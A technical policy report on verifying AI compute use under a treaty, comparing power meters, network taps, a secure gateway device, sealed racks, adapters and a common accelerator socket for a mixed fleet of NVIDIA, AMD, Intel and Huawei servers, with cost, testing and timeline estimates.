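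Both studies used a single H200 on a card with its own power cables. A coil on the supply to an SXM or OAM baseboard would instead measure all eight accelerators together. Reaching these cables also requires opening the server.

### Power at the rack or the building

A meter further out can be used to look for a slower pattern. In a large training run, thousands of accelerators compute at the same time and then exchange results. They repeat this cycle about once a second, so the cluster's power draw rises and falls. Inference has no such regular cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that follows the cycle as it speeds up or slows down. In the paper's simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

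The method needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. A meter that averaged over a full second would miss a cycle of exactly one second. Every reading would cover one high phase and one low phase, so all the readings would be the same. The one reading per second that accelerator cards must provide to the BMC would be too slow.

Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight ways to hide the cycle, and only one defeated their method: varying the work in each step by extreme amounts. This hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings. Over a full day, they still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small training experiments, the operator needed 93–267% more computation to get an equally good model this way.

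These results come from a model of a data centre's power, not from measurements of a real one. Other machines with a regular cycle can also cause false alarms. A bigger gap is that Kimpson and colleagues did not model an energy store large enough to flatten the cycle completely, and such a store could be quite small. Suppose a 120-kilowatt rack drops to 84 kilowatts for a third of every second. Its average is 108 kilowatts, so to hide the drop the store has to absorb

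(108,000 − 84,000) watts × ⅓ second = 8,000 joules, or about 2 watt-hours.

A laptop battery holds many times that much energy. The electronics would have to handle 24 kilowatts, so the energy store would not be trivial to build, but it might cost much less than doubling the computation. Operators also have a legitimate reason to install one, because large power swings cause problems for the grid. A verifier would therefore have to put the meter between the store and the accelerators, and check that nobody had hidden another store inside the rack.

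A clamp doesn't touch the metal, so differences in voltage matter less than they would for an interposer, and the size of the current matters more. A 120-kilowatt rack draws about 2,200 amps at 54 volts, probably through a thick copper bar. At 800 volts it would draw 150 amps through a much thinner conductor, so the same clamp might not suit both.

The clamp has to surround only the supply wire, because the return wire carries an equal current in the opposite direction and the two magnetic fields cancel. An ordinary power cord holds both wires, so installers would need a short extension lead that separates them and matches the rack's plug. On a direct-current supply, they would also need a different sensor, because the coil used on the H200 does not detect changes slower than 34 hertz. Installers could add these parts without help from the accelerator's maker.

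### From power to an amount of computation

A rule may limit how much computation goes into a model, which is harder to measure than whether training is happening. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the hours accelerators were active with the hours the declared work should have taken. The second figure depends on utilisation, the share of its peak speed that an accelerator achieves, which can range from below 1% to around 90%.

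If the verifier assumes 50% and the operator secretly achieves 60%, the declared work takes only 50/60 of the expected time, which leaves a sixth of the accelerator hours free for something else. On a site with 10,000 accelerators, that equals about 1,700 accelerators. But if an honest operator achieves only 40%, a fifth of its hours will look suspicious.

More detailed measurement reduces the error. A few standard electricity meters can cover a whole data centre, but their total includes processors, switches and cooling, which the verifier has to subtract. Measuring each accelerator separately is most precise, but it might require interposers inside the server, which would again have to fit different boards.

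### Taps on the network

Baker and colleagues compare network taps, which copy passing data, at two levels. The table also includes the data centre's outside connection, based on Cankaya and colleagues' estimate for a site with 100,000 accelerators that sends text to users.

| Level | Data rate | How open the technology is | What a tap misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator: HBM or NVLink | Terabytes per second | Proprietary, or sealed in the accelerator's package | Little, if it covers every link |
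| Server or above: NICs, cables and switches | About 100 gigabytes per second | More open and modular | Traffic inside the server or rack |
| Outside connection | About 40 gigabytes per second for the whole site | Ordinary internet equipment | Everything that stays on the site |

Even at the middle level, a full copy would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so the taps would have to keep random samples. Baker and colleagues propose rerunning some of the captured programs on secure chips to check that the programs do what the operator claims. But those programs normally travel from the host to the accelerators within the server, so a tap on an outside cable can't record them. If a tap could also send data, it might fill most of a cluster's memory with random numbers and then request them back. Getting them back would show that little room was left for a hidden model.

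A module outside the server could attach to the scale-out cable, which NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Huawei servers all have, including those with no replaceable NIC. A tap there would still miss traffic on the scale-up links. Even where those links leave the tray, an external device would need the same proprietary receivers to read them as one inside the server.

A verifier could instead limit the traffic without reading it. Scher and Thiergart consider this especially promising. They give the example of 128 accelerators with fast links among themselves but a very slow link to everything else. If each produces 2,000 tokens (fragments of words) per second and sends 200 bytes per token, the group needs

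128 × 2,000 × 200 = 51 million bytes per second, or about 0.4 gigabits per second.

A one-gigabit link would be enough for this. But if the group were part of a larger training run for a model with 100 billion weights, it might have to send two bytes per weight after every step:

100 billion × 2 × 8 = 1,600 gigabits, or about 27 minutes on that link.

A step normally takes about a second, so ordinary training across several groups would be far too slow. The limit works the same way whatever protocol the accelerators use. But it would be awkward for Huawei, because a CloudMatrix384 would have to be divided into three groups, with most of the UB links between them disconnected. Scher and Thiergart also warn that developers are getting better at distributed training, so the permitted speed might have to fall over time.

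### The Secure Gateway Device

The outermost attachment point is the connection between the data centre and the rest of the world. Cankaya and colleagues designed the Secure Gateway Device for this point, to stop an operator from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work. It is a design specification that still needs testing. A request from a user would pass through it as follows:

1. The data centre's ordinary gateway removes the encryption that protected the request on the internet.
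2. The device overwrites any part of the message's header that the sender could have chosen freely, since those choices could carry a hidden message. It also releases data on a fixed schedule, so that nobody can signal through timing.
3. It hashes the contents and sends only the hash to the verifier.
4. The request continues to the servers, and the reply goes through the same treatment on its way out.
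5. Later, the verifier selects some of the hashes. The operator gives the matching records to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and compares the results.

Some header values must be unpredictable to keep the network secure, so the device can't set them all to zero. The two sides generate these values together by each committing to a random number before learning the other's. The device then combines the two numbers, so neither side can choose the result.

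This is also the design mentioned at the start that needs no processor trusted by both sides. It relies on optical splitters, passive parts that divide the light in a fibre and send a copy to a second receiver. The operator uses one to confirm that only correct hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier uses others to check the operator's components. Optical isolators pass light in only one direction, so each side can observe the other's equipment without interfering with it.

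Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. At a site with 100,000 accelerators, the operator would have to store at most about 1,260 petabytes of records a year. They estimate the drives would cost €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a site.

The device is meant to catch results leaving the site, not covert computing inside it. An operator could train a forbidden model, use it on the same site and send out only a short answer. Larger leaks are possible too. Because repeated runs of a model don't match exactly, the secure facility has to tolerate small differences, and an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. For 200,000 accelerators working at full capacity, this comes to

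200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second,

which is enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Cankaya and colleagues think that making the computation exactly repeatable could close most of this gap.

The design also assumes that somebody is physically monitoring the building. A hidden cable or radio transmitter would bypass the device completely.

### Sealing a tray or a rack

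Power meters and network taps have a similar problem, because they are useful only if every cable passes through them. A tamper-evident enclosure around a tray or rack could ensure this, and its builders would not need to know how the boards inside work. Baker and colleagues list suitable server enclosures among the things engineers still have to develop.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 accelerator-hours, based on Meta's Llama 3 training run. The table applies that rate to enclosures of different sizes, although Huawei's systems may fail at a different rate.

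| Sealed unit | Accelerators | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| NVL72 tray | 4 | 17 months |
| Eight-accelerator server | 8 | 9 months |
| NVL72 rack | 72 | 29 days |
| CloudMatrix384 | 384 | 5 days |

A site with 100,000 accelerators would have about 48 failures a day. If each required a technician to break one seal, tray enclosures would expose 192 accelerators a day to possible tampering, and rack enclosures would expose 3,456. Technicians could instead swap out the whole sealed tray and repair it in a room that inspectors supervise. But in an NVL72, sealing the trays separately would leave the NVLink connections between them outside the seals.

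Liquid-cooled machines are easier to enclose securely than air-cooled ones. Huawei's air-cooled Atlas 650E can use 14.5 kilowatts. If the air warms by 15°C, the fans have to move about 800 litres of it per second through openings that must keep out tools and probes. About a quarter of a litre of water per second would carry the same heat, and the enclosure would need only two small holes for the pipes.

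### Do board differences still matter?

The case for staying outside is strongest if a treaty limits only very large training runs. A run on thousands of accelerators uses megawatts of power and normally must send data between racks, whether the accelerators come from NVIDIA or Huawei. The verifier could seal each rack, measure its power and limit its traffic without knowing what socket is inside. For 100,000 accelerators in NVL72 racks, it would need about 1,400 sets of equipment instead of 100,000 modules, and it could keep much of that equipment when the accelerators changed. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) also suggest in *How to Catch a GPU* that outside measurements might cover accelerators with no built-in security, though they leave open whether this works in every case.

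This argument is right about connectors, but the verifier must still account for differences between accelerators when it interprets the data. Kimpson's alarm needs a recording of declared work on the accelerator it monitors. Estimating total computation requires knowing the accelerator's true peak speed, and the Secure Gateway Device relies on a facility that can repeat the work on identical hardware or emulate it accurately. These problems are still easier than fitting a board into every server, because a few laboratories could do much of the work.

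A more serious objection is that a network tap, like a replacement NIC, misses a job that stays within one rack or SuperPoD. This will get worse if developers need less computation to reach a given level of capability. Baker and colleagues therefore expect outside measurements to be most useful when a small amount of undeclared computation is not a major concern, probably in the early years of an agreement.

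### The five tests outside the server

| Test | Power meter | Tap on scale-out cables | Secure Gateway Device | Sealed tray or rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical fit | Good, with a few clamp sizes and adapter leads | Good on optical fibre | Good, since it stays away from the servers | Needs a design for each size and cooling system |
| Power and signals | Any maker, within the sensor's current range | Must match the network's speed | Must match the site's outside links | Few requirements |
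| Protocol | None | Mostly public | Public | None |
| Evidence | When accelerators work, and perhaps whether they are training | Cooperation between servers or racks | Data entering and leaving the site | None by itself |
| Main way to bypass it | Smooth the load or add another supply | Keep the work on scale-up links | Keep the work on the site or add another link | Tamper during repairs |

An unmetered backup generator could also power a hidden run. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the meter readings against the site's cooling equipment and heat output, because several megawatts of heat are harder to hide than a cable.

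## How many versions would a mixed fleet need, and could a common socket reduce them?

A fleet of NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Huawei servers would need between one and about five hardware versions of a verification module, depending on where the module attached. A module on the network cables would need the fewest versions. One at the accelerator socket would need the most, but it could gather the best evidence there. A common core with adapters would leave less hardware for two governments to inspect, but engineers would still have to test it with every server and firmware version. A common socket designed into future servers could reduce the number of versions to one, though probably not before 2030.

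### An example fleet

Suppose a treaty covers HGX H100 servers, GB200 NVL72 racks, servers with AMD's MI300X or Intel's Gaudi 3 on OAM boards, and Huawei's CloudMatrix384 nodes. The table shows how well one module design for each attachment point would work in each system.

- **Direct fit** means that the module works without changes.
- **Adapter** means that its main electronics can stay the same, but it needs a different board, lead or layer of software.
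- **Redesign** means that somebody has to change the main electronics or the server itself.

| Attachment point | HGX H100 | GB200 NVL72 | OAM servers | CloudMatrix384 | Hardware versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator socket | Redesign | Redesign, since it has no socket | Adapter for power, redesign for each maker's data | Not publicly known | 5 |
| BMC, over the management network | Adapter (software) | Adapter (software) | Adapter (software) | Adapter (software) | 1 |
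| DC-SCM slot | Adapter (software), where the slot exists | Adapter (smaller board) | Not publicly known | Not publicly known | 3 or more |
| PCIe slot | Direct fit, if a slot is free | Adapter (drive-bay board) | Adapter (software) | Not publicly known | 2 or more |
| NIC | Direct fit | Adapter (board for the tray) | AMD: usually direct fit. Intel: redesign | Redesign | 3 |
| Scale-out cable | Direct fit | Direct fit | Direct fit | Direct fit | 1 per network speed |

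The five versions at the accelerator socket are an SXM5 interposer, separate OAM interposers for AMD and Intel, a device for Huawei's module, and a rebuilt board for the NVL72. If the module measured only power, four would be enough, because AMD's and Intel's accelerators could share an interposer.

The control card's three versions are horizontal, vertical and NVL72-sized, and servers without the slot would need others. The three NIC versions are an ordinary network card, a board for the NVL72 tray, and a device on the cable for Gaudi 3 and Ascend, whose network ports are on the accelerator.

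These numbers cover only one generation of hardware. If each maker released a new generation every year and operators kept servers for four years, a fleet would contain four generations at once. A change of socket in every generation would then require

5 × 4 = 20 versions.

The true number would be lower, because makers sometimes keep a socket for several years. But a new generation can also make other attachment points harder to use. On the HGX B300, NVIDIA moved the NICs onto the accelerator baseboard, so the NIC entry for that server would change from "direct fit" to "redesign".

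### One core, several adapters

Designers could avoid building each version from scratch by putting the most sensitive parts in a common core. The core would hold the secret keys, the clock, the random number generator, the evidence log and the program that checks the log against the treaty. It would also accept or reject updates. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, the device installs an update only if it has valid signatures from enough of the named parties. A small change to a setting could require fewer signatures than a new program.

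An adapter would connect this core to one server design. Depending on the server, it would have to change some or all of the following:

- the shape of the connector and the order of its pins
- the supply voltage
- the protocol, so that a request from the core becomes a command the server accepts
- the names and units in the reply, so that the core receives the same kind of record from every maker

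Antmicro's control card already has a similar structure. Its processor sits on a small standard module, which plugs into a carrier card with the server's connector. A designer could keep the module and change the carrier, though each new server might still need its own FPGA configurations.

A common core could save a lot of design work. Petrie and Aarne estimate 10 to 40 person-years for an open Guarantee Processor, so four separate designs might take 40 to 160. If each adapter took three person-years, which is only an assumption, one core and four adapters would take

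10 + (4 × 3) = 22 person-years at the low end, and 40 + (4 × 3) = 52 at the high end.

Inspectors would also have only one core design to learn and to compare with physical samples.

Translating the records is difficult. Suppose a treaty limits a cluster to 10,000 processors, but the adapter for Huawei's 910C reports the number of two-processor modules. An operator could connect 20,000 processors and appear to be exactly at the limit.

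The differences are greater if the core has to check the accelerators' calculations. In *Mind the Gap*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran more than 100,000 variants of real AI models on five accelerators and found 40 platform-specific problems. The newer platforms from Huawei and Apple supported at least 17% fewer basic operations than NVIDIA's. An adapter that described every job in common terms would have to handle these gaps, and the core would need to know how much two correct answers could differ.

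### Why an adapter needs as much trust as the core

The core can sign only what the adapter delivers. If eight accelerators are each drawing 700 watts but the adapter reports two of them as idle, the core will produce a valid signature for a false record. The signature proves that nobody changed the record after it reached the core, but not that the record was accurate when it arrived.

An adapter that only connects the pins of one plug to the pins of another needs very little trust, because inspectors can check it with a multimeter and an X-ray. An adapter that translates protocols contains a chip with its own firmware, which inspectors have to examine as carefully as the core. Ilhan and colleagues, in a survey cited by Cankaya and colleagues, conclude that no single inspection technique gives enough assurance about a chip against a highly capable adversary. An attacker could hide a malicious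 circuit in a design bought from another company, alter the doping of a few transistors, or swap the silicon inside the package. Four translating adapters would give the attacker four more chips to tamper with.

Designers could move the translation into the core and keep the adapters passive. This seems sensible for management data, which is slow and mostly needs different software. For data from the scale-up links, the core would need receivers for each maker's signals, which would make it much larger and harder to audit.

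If the accelerator signed its own readings, the adapter could withhold one but not alter it. As with the BMC, though, current management standards don't require accelerators to sign readings.

Inspectors could also compare samples of the adapter's input and output. If an adapter falsified one record in a thousand, Cankaya and colleagues' formula for random checks gives the chance of catching at least one false record among 3,200 as

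1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 96%.

This works only if the inspectors have a copy of the input made before it reached the adapter. A passive splitter can provide one on an optical cable. Inside a server, they would need another tap, which would also have to fit the hardware and be trusted.

A common core also creates a risk, because one backdoor in it could undermine verification across the fleet. Ansari argues that even a state could not plausibly tamper with thousands of chips one by one, but could add a backdoor at the factory and compromise a whole production run. Unrelated modules would be harder to compromise together, though each would probably receive less scrutiny.

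### How versions multiply into tests

A common core doesn't remove the need to test it in each server. Suppose that the fleet has four server types, and that each type has three versions of BMC firmware in use, two of the host's start-up firmware and three of the accelerator's firmware. During an update, the verification module also has two versions of its own firmware. The number of combinations is

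4 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 144.

A fifth server type would add another 36, even if the module fitted it without an adapter.

Engineers can reduce this number by starting with a combination that works and changing one component at a time. Each server type then needs one test of the starting combination, two for the other BMC versions, one for the other start-up firmware, two for the other accelerator versions and one for the module's update. That makes seven combinations per type, or 28 in total. This method can miss faults that appear only when two or three particular versions are combined.

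### Meta's experience with its own network card

*From ASIC to Fleet*, by Gupta, Duyck and colleagues (2026), shows how much work this can involve. Meta designed a network card called fbnic for its general-purpose servers and went from using it in a few thousand hosts to hundreds of thousands in less than a year. It introduced the card on several new server platforms at the same time. Each platform had a new BMC codebase and a PCIe retimer, and Meta also had to support rack switches from several makers.

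Meta built a laboratory that runs 58 hardware test cases, covering power failures, unstable links, realistic workloads and starting a server over the network. It checks compatibility with every supported combination of BMC firmware, start-up firmware, retimer firmware and switch maker. For the card's own firmware and driver, it mostly changes one component at a time. Five sets of tests run daily:

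- One combines the newest driver with stable firmware.
- One combines the newest firmware with a stable driver and kernel, the central part of the operating system.
- Three combine the newest firmware with each of three kernels in production use.

Firmware that passes then goes through weekly tests that last several days.

If each of the 58 tests took half an hour, running them on all 144 combinations in the example fleet would take

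144 × 58 × 0.5 = 4,176 hours,

or about 25 weeks on one machine running day and night. Testing only the 28 combinations would take about five weeks. A laboratory with several servers of each type could work much faster, but it would need those servers, including Huawei's.

Serious faults still reached Meta's working servers, including one that depended on a timing difference that would not appear in any connector standard. A power-saving feature in the host processor sometimes delayed PCIe traffic by 50 to 70 microseconds. The affected card dropped data because its 384-kilobyte buffer fills in about 30 microseconds at 100 gigabits per second. Other companies' cards had larger buffers and were unaffected. A verification card might therefore work well in one server and lose evidence in another with the same slot.

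Another fault silently corrupted the host's memory. The card's firmware had a timing error, and PCIe delays made that error more likely to cause harm. Many servers had also set the IOMMU to pass addresses through unchanged, so nothing stopped the card from writing data to the wrong place. Tests that changed one component at a time could easily have missed this fault. NVIDIA's direct memory reads require the IOMMU to use the same pass-through setting or to have translation turned off, so a verification card with a similar bug could damage the operator's work.

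In the first month of Meta's measurements, 9.11% of capacity on one server type was unexpectedly unavailable. Six months later the figure was 0.74%, about the same as with other companies' cards. At those rates, a training system of 2,000 servers would have about 182 unavailable at first and 15 later. The comparison is rough, because Meta's figures include failures from all causes and one early fault in the card accounts for much of the difference. But missing servers disrupt a large training run more than they disrupt most of Meta's ordinary services, so a treaty should allow for a long trial before modules are installed everywhere.

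### How much of this would work between rival states?

Meta controlled the card, its firmware, the driver, the servers and the network. When a card failed, Meta could automatically collect the card's internal state and the host's system logs. A government is unlikely to give a rival the system logs of its AI servers, so the module's designers would often have to diagnose faults with much less information.

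In that respect, a verifier would be more like an outside supplier than like Meta. Gupta and colleagues report that firmware bugs in suppliers' cards typically took about five months to resolve, and one fix took 52 weeks. Meta had a tested fix for its own memory fault in five weeks and needed about six more to install it everywhere. Under a treaty, each fix might also need both governments' signatures.

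Meta also simplified its firmware in a way that a verifier could not copy. It put most of the card's control logic in the Linux driver, which left fewer than ten firmware commands while the card was running, compared with more than 170 on a typical supplier's card. Meta can patch the driver within days, and anyone can read its source code. But the driver runs on the host, which the operator would control under a treaty. A verification module would therefore have to keep its important logic in its own hardware, where every correction requires new firmware.

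Meta's testing methods would carry over better. Two countries could run matching laboratories, test the same firmware and start with a few servers. Gupta and colleagues count hardware testing and targeted upgrades among the practices that don't depend on custom chips. The accelerator makers would have to supply new servers and firmware before release, or the laboratories' testing would always lag behind releases.

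The treaty would also have to specify what happens while a module is faulty. In one incident, about 3% of Meta's new cards could not start their servers over the network, because a change elsewhere had introduced messages too large for the card's start-up driver. Meta needed three weeks to find the cause and six to recover. If the same share of a 2,000-server system failed, 60 servers would be out of use. If operators could remove faulty modules and carry on working, they might be tempted to invent faults. Keeping the affected servers switched off would prevent this, but honest operators would lose the use of their servers because of the verifier's mistakes.

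### What a purpose-built socket would have to fix

A socket designed into future servers would make most adapters unnecessary. Petrie and Aarne recommend standardising the hardware and logical interfaces so that a module can work with new accelerators, but they don't specify those interfaces. The problems with existing connectors suggest what a specification should contain.

| Part of the specification | What it must fix | What can go wrong without it |
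|---|---|---|
| Connector | Size, position, one function for each pin, and room for cooling | NVIDIA's control card for the NVL72 has the standard signals but a smaller board |
| Power | Voltage, current, and whether power stays on when the server is off | Many power supplies can't deliver a control card's full allowance in standby |
| Data access | What the module can read, how fast, and whether anyone can block it | A PCIe card fits, but NVIDIA's confidential computing blocks its memory reads |
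| Protocol | Message formats, units and the meaning of each field | Intel puts its power readings in a section for its own extensions |
| Sealing | What the enclosure surrounds, and how the module confirms which accelerator it is monitoring | An operator moves the module to a test board and feeds it false readings |

Data access is likely to be the hardest part to negotiate. OAM leaves it out, so AMD and Intel run different protocols over the same pins. The new specification would need to require every maker to provide a minimum, perhaps read-only access to all of the HBM, a count of operations, and the amount of data sent over each link.

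A common socket need not have a very fast connection. A single lane of fifth-generation PCIe could carry a random sample of 300 memory pages in about 5 milliseconds, so a small connector would be enough for sampling. Copying all the traffic between accelerators would require far more lanes, and probably a new socket whenever the links became faster.

The reads would also have to work while confidential computing is on, so the accelerator would have to accept the module as a trusted device. Model developers would have good reason to worry, because a module that can read all the memory could be used to steal a model. The specification should therefore limit what can leave the module, for example to hashes and signed findings, and let the operator check every outgoing message.

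An operator could still leave the socket empty. Making the module an Interlock would prevent this, but the module would then have to carry the full traffic. Alternatively, the accelerator could refuse to start until an approved module identified itself. That would allow a much simpler module, but security would depend on the accelerator maker's firmware.

Even a well-specified socket can't guarantee that the data are true. NVIDIA or Huawei could build a chip that sent false data to the correct pins in the correct format. Inspectors would still have to compare the module's records with power and network measurements, and examine randomly chosen accelerators.

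### How long a new socket would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate that hardware built into accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unmonitored accelerators in frontier AI development. They allow 1 to 4 years to add the hardware to all leading accelerator designs. They then add 2.7 to 3.9 years for new accelerators to displace old ones, using data from the research institute Epoch AI:

1 + 2.7 = 3.7 years

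4 + 3.9 = 7.9 years.

If the accelerator makers started active work in January 2027, the result would arrive between September 2030 and late 2034. Negotiations would come before that work. The Open Compute Project announced the OAM design only nine months after Zhao's first draft, but the companies involved all wanted a common module and didn't have to agree on who could read whose memory.

The design stage is the less certain half of the estimate. Petrie and Aarne call their figure rough because NVIDIA doesn't publish its engineering schedules. A socket might take less time to design than a complete built-in flexHEG, because the Guarantee Processor would be in the removable module. Makers could add power and PCIe pins by changing the circuit board. Unrestricted memory access and reliable operation counts would probably require new firmware or a change to the chip.

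The replacement stage has better evidence. Epoch AI analyzed five chip designs since NVIDIA's V100 and found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and its last use to train a frontier model, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. Using that range for the replacement stage gives a total of 3.3 to 8.5 years. Ansari repeats an estimate by Aarne and colleagues of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for widespread deployment, or 5.5 to 8 years in all. This estimate is not independent of the flexHEG one, because Aarne co-wrote both.

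Replacement is quick only while the total stock of accelerators is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of NVIDIA's installed chips has grown by about 2.3 times a year since 2019. Suppose that every accelerator sold after a certain date has the socket and that operators keep all their old ones. After *t* years, the share of computing power without a socket is

1 ÷ 2.3*ᵗ*.

The table compares this with slower growth of 1.5 times a year.

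| Years after all new accelerators have the socket | Share without it, at 2.3 times a year | Share without it, at 1.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 67% |
| 2 | 19% | 44% |
| 3 | 8% | 30% |
| 4 | 4% | 20% |

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023.

Even a small share can be a lot of hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's total AI computing capacity at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, all of which would lack the socket. That is enough for more than 900 clusters of 16,000 H100s, about the number of accelerators Meta used for Llama 3. Owners will not scrap this hardware soon. *What happens to old AI chips* (Ma, 2025) reports an analyst's view that older chips remain useful and lose value fairly slowly. They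 may no longer train the most advanced models, but they would matter under a treaty with a low limit on computation.

### Retrofitting in the meantime

If a retrofit took the 2 to 4 years that Petrie and Aarne consider possible, work started in January 2027 would finish between 2029 and 2031, whereas the socket would arrive in late 2030 at the earliest. The retrofit would also cover accelerators that operators already own.

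New generations arrive quickly enough to complicate both approaches. NVIDIA's B200 appeared in late 2024 and made up most of the company's AI chip sales by mid-2025, according to Epoch AI. The newer B300 then overtook it, and Vera Rubin racks began shipping in August 2026. An adapter that took two years to develop could therefore arrive after a newer server had replaced its own as the main product on sale. Makers could reduce this delay by giving the designers documents before release, but those are the documents they most want to keep secret.

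One to four hardware generations might ship without a common socket while it is being designed, but each later generation could accept the same module without repeating that delay. NVIDIA's recent history suggests that a new product with the socket could dominate sales within a year.

The two approaches could share a core. Designers would first agree on how the core communicates with whatever it plugs into, then build adapters for the servers already in use. Future servers would have a socket that accepted the core directly. Until the old servers were retired, the fleet would have one more version to support, and the adapters would need testing and repair for years after the socket was introduced. But the two governments would not have to restart their audit of the core, and new accelerators would no longer need new adapters.

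This plan depends on the retrofit being easy, which is doubtful for a mixed fleet. Meta fully controlled its servers and still needed months to make one network card reliable. A joint project would have to support several makers' servers with less access to each. It also could not begin work on Huawei's socket until somebody supplied the drawings or a server to measure.
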